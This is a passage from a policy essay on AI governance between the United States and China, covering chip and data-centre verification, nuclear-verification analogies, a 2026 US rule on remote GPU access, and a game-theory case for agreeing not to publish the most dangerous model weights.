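| Tracking chip shipments | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Chips that confirm their own location | Low |
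| Chips that enforce limits on their use | Low |
| Protecting weights against theft | Medium |
| Restricting the publication of weights | High |
| Models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses | Low |

Inspectors could find and count chips fairly soon, but they would struggle to tell remotely what a chip was doing. Barnett and colleagues also consider stopping the production of new AI chips. Rivals could easily verify a halt, because the factories are large, costly and fragile. MIRI suggests chip production as an earlier red line for the same reason. But a halt would sacrifice many of AI's benefits, which most governments seem unlikely to accept.

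Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warn AI researchers against confusing two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA checks whether nuclear material has gone missing from a country's civilian programme. Arms control treaties let rivals check whether each is keeping its promises, through methods that range from very intrusive inspections to monitoring entirely from a distance. Inspecting one company's data centres is closer to the IAEA's work, while an agreement between Washington and Beijing to limit training would need verification like that in arms control treaties. Panda and McKeon say the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, even where the technology was available, and they expect the same for AI.

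Released weights undermine chip controls more completely than any of these problems. A country that has a bomb design still needs enriched uranium. With a published model, the training is already done, so a user needs only enough machines to run it, a small fraction of what the developer needed to train it. Chip controls can delay the successor to Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they can't take K3.1 Pro away from anyone. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat limits on open release as essential to most plans for a halt.

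### The American rule on remote use

Until late 2026, Chinese laboratories could use Nvidia's advanced chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

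The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If each open release were still two months behind the best closed model, lengthening the interval between releases from six months to twelve would raise the average lag from five months to eight. The lag could grow further, because a laboratory with fewer chips might also be further behind on the day of release. Defenders would gain some time to fix flaws, unless other open developers released comparable models sooner.

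The chip rule restrains only one side, which limits its use for joint control. One work Hatz reviewed concludes from the Baruch Plan that a rival won't regard a proposal as fair if it preserves the proposer's lead. China could likewise see the chip rule as unfair and work harder to make its own chips. In early December the US Congress was still considering stricter controls.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

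In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached a narrow agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in launching nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*).

The 2026 talks covered more topics but produced little in writing. After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people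 must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

It is unclear whether any of these measures covers private misuse. The promise about military decisions doesn't, and the content of Trump's guardrails hasn't been published. The incident channel might cover it, if the two governments count a criminal's use of an AI model as an incident.

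They do have a shared interest, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other states. Suppose a country gains 2 when its companies publish powerful models, and each country's releases harm both countries by 1.5 each through crime and sabotage. Publishing then leaves a country 0.5 better off whatever the other does, but if both publish, each ends up with −1. Both would do better if neither published, because each would end up with 0.

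An agreement not to publish the most dangerous models would also be easier to check than a limit on secret training, because anyone can see a public release, although a government could still pass off a deliberate release as a theft. The agreement would restrict China more than the United States, since the leading American laboratories mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies publish theirs. In the 1960s, by contrast, both superpowers had allies to restrain. To reach an agreement now, the United States would probably have to offer China something other than matching restraint, most obviously access to chips.
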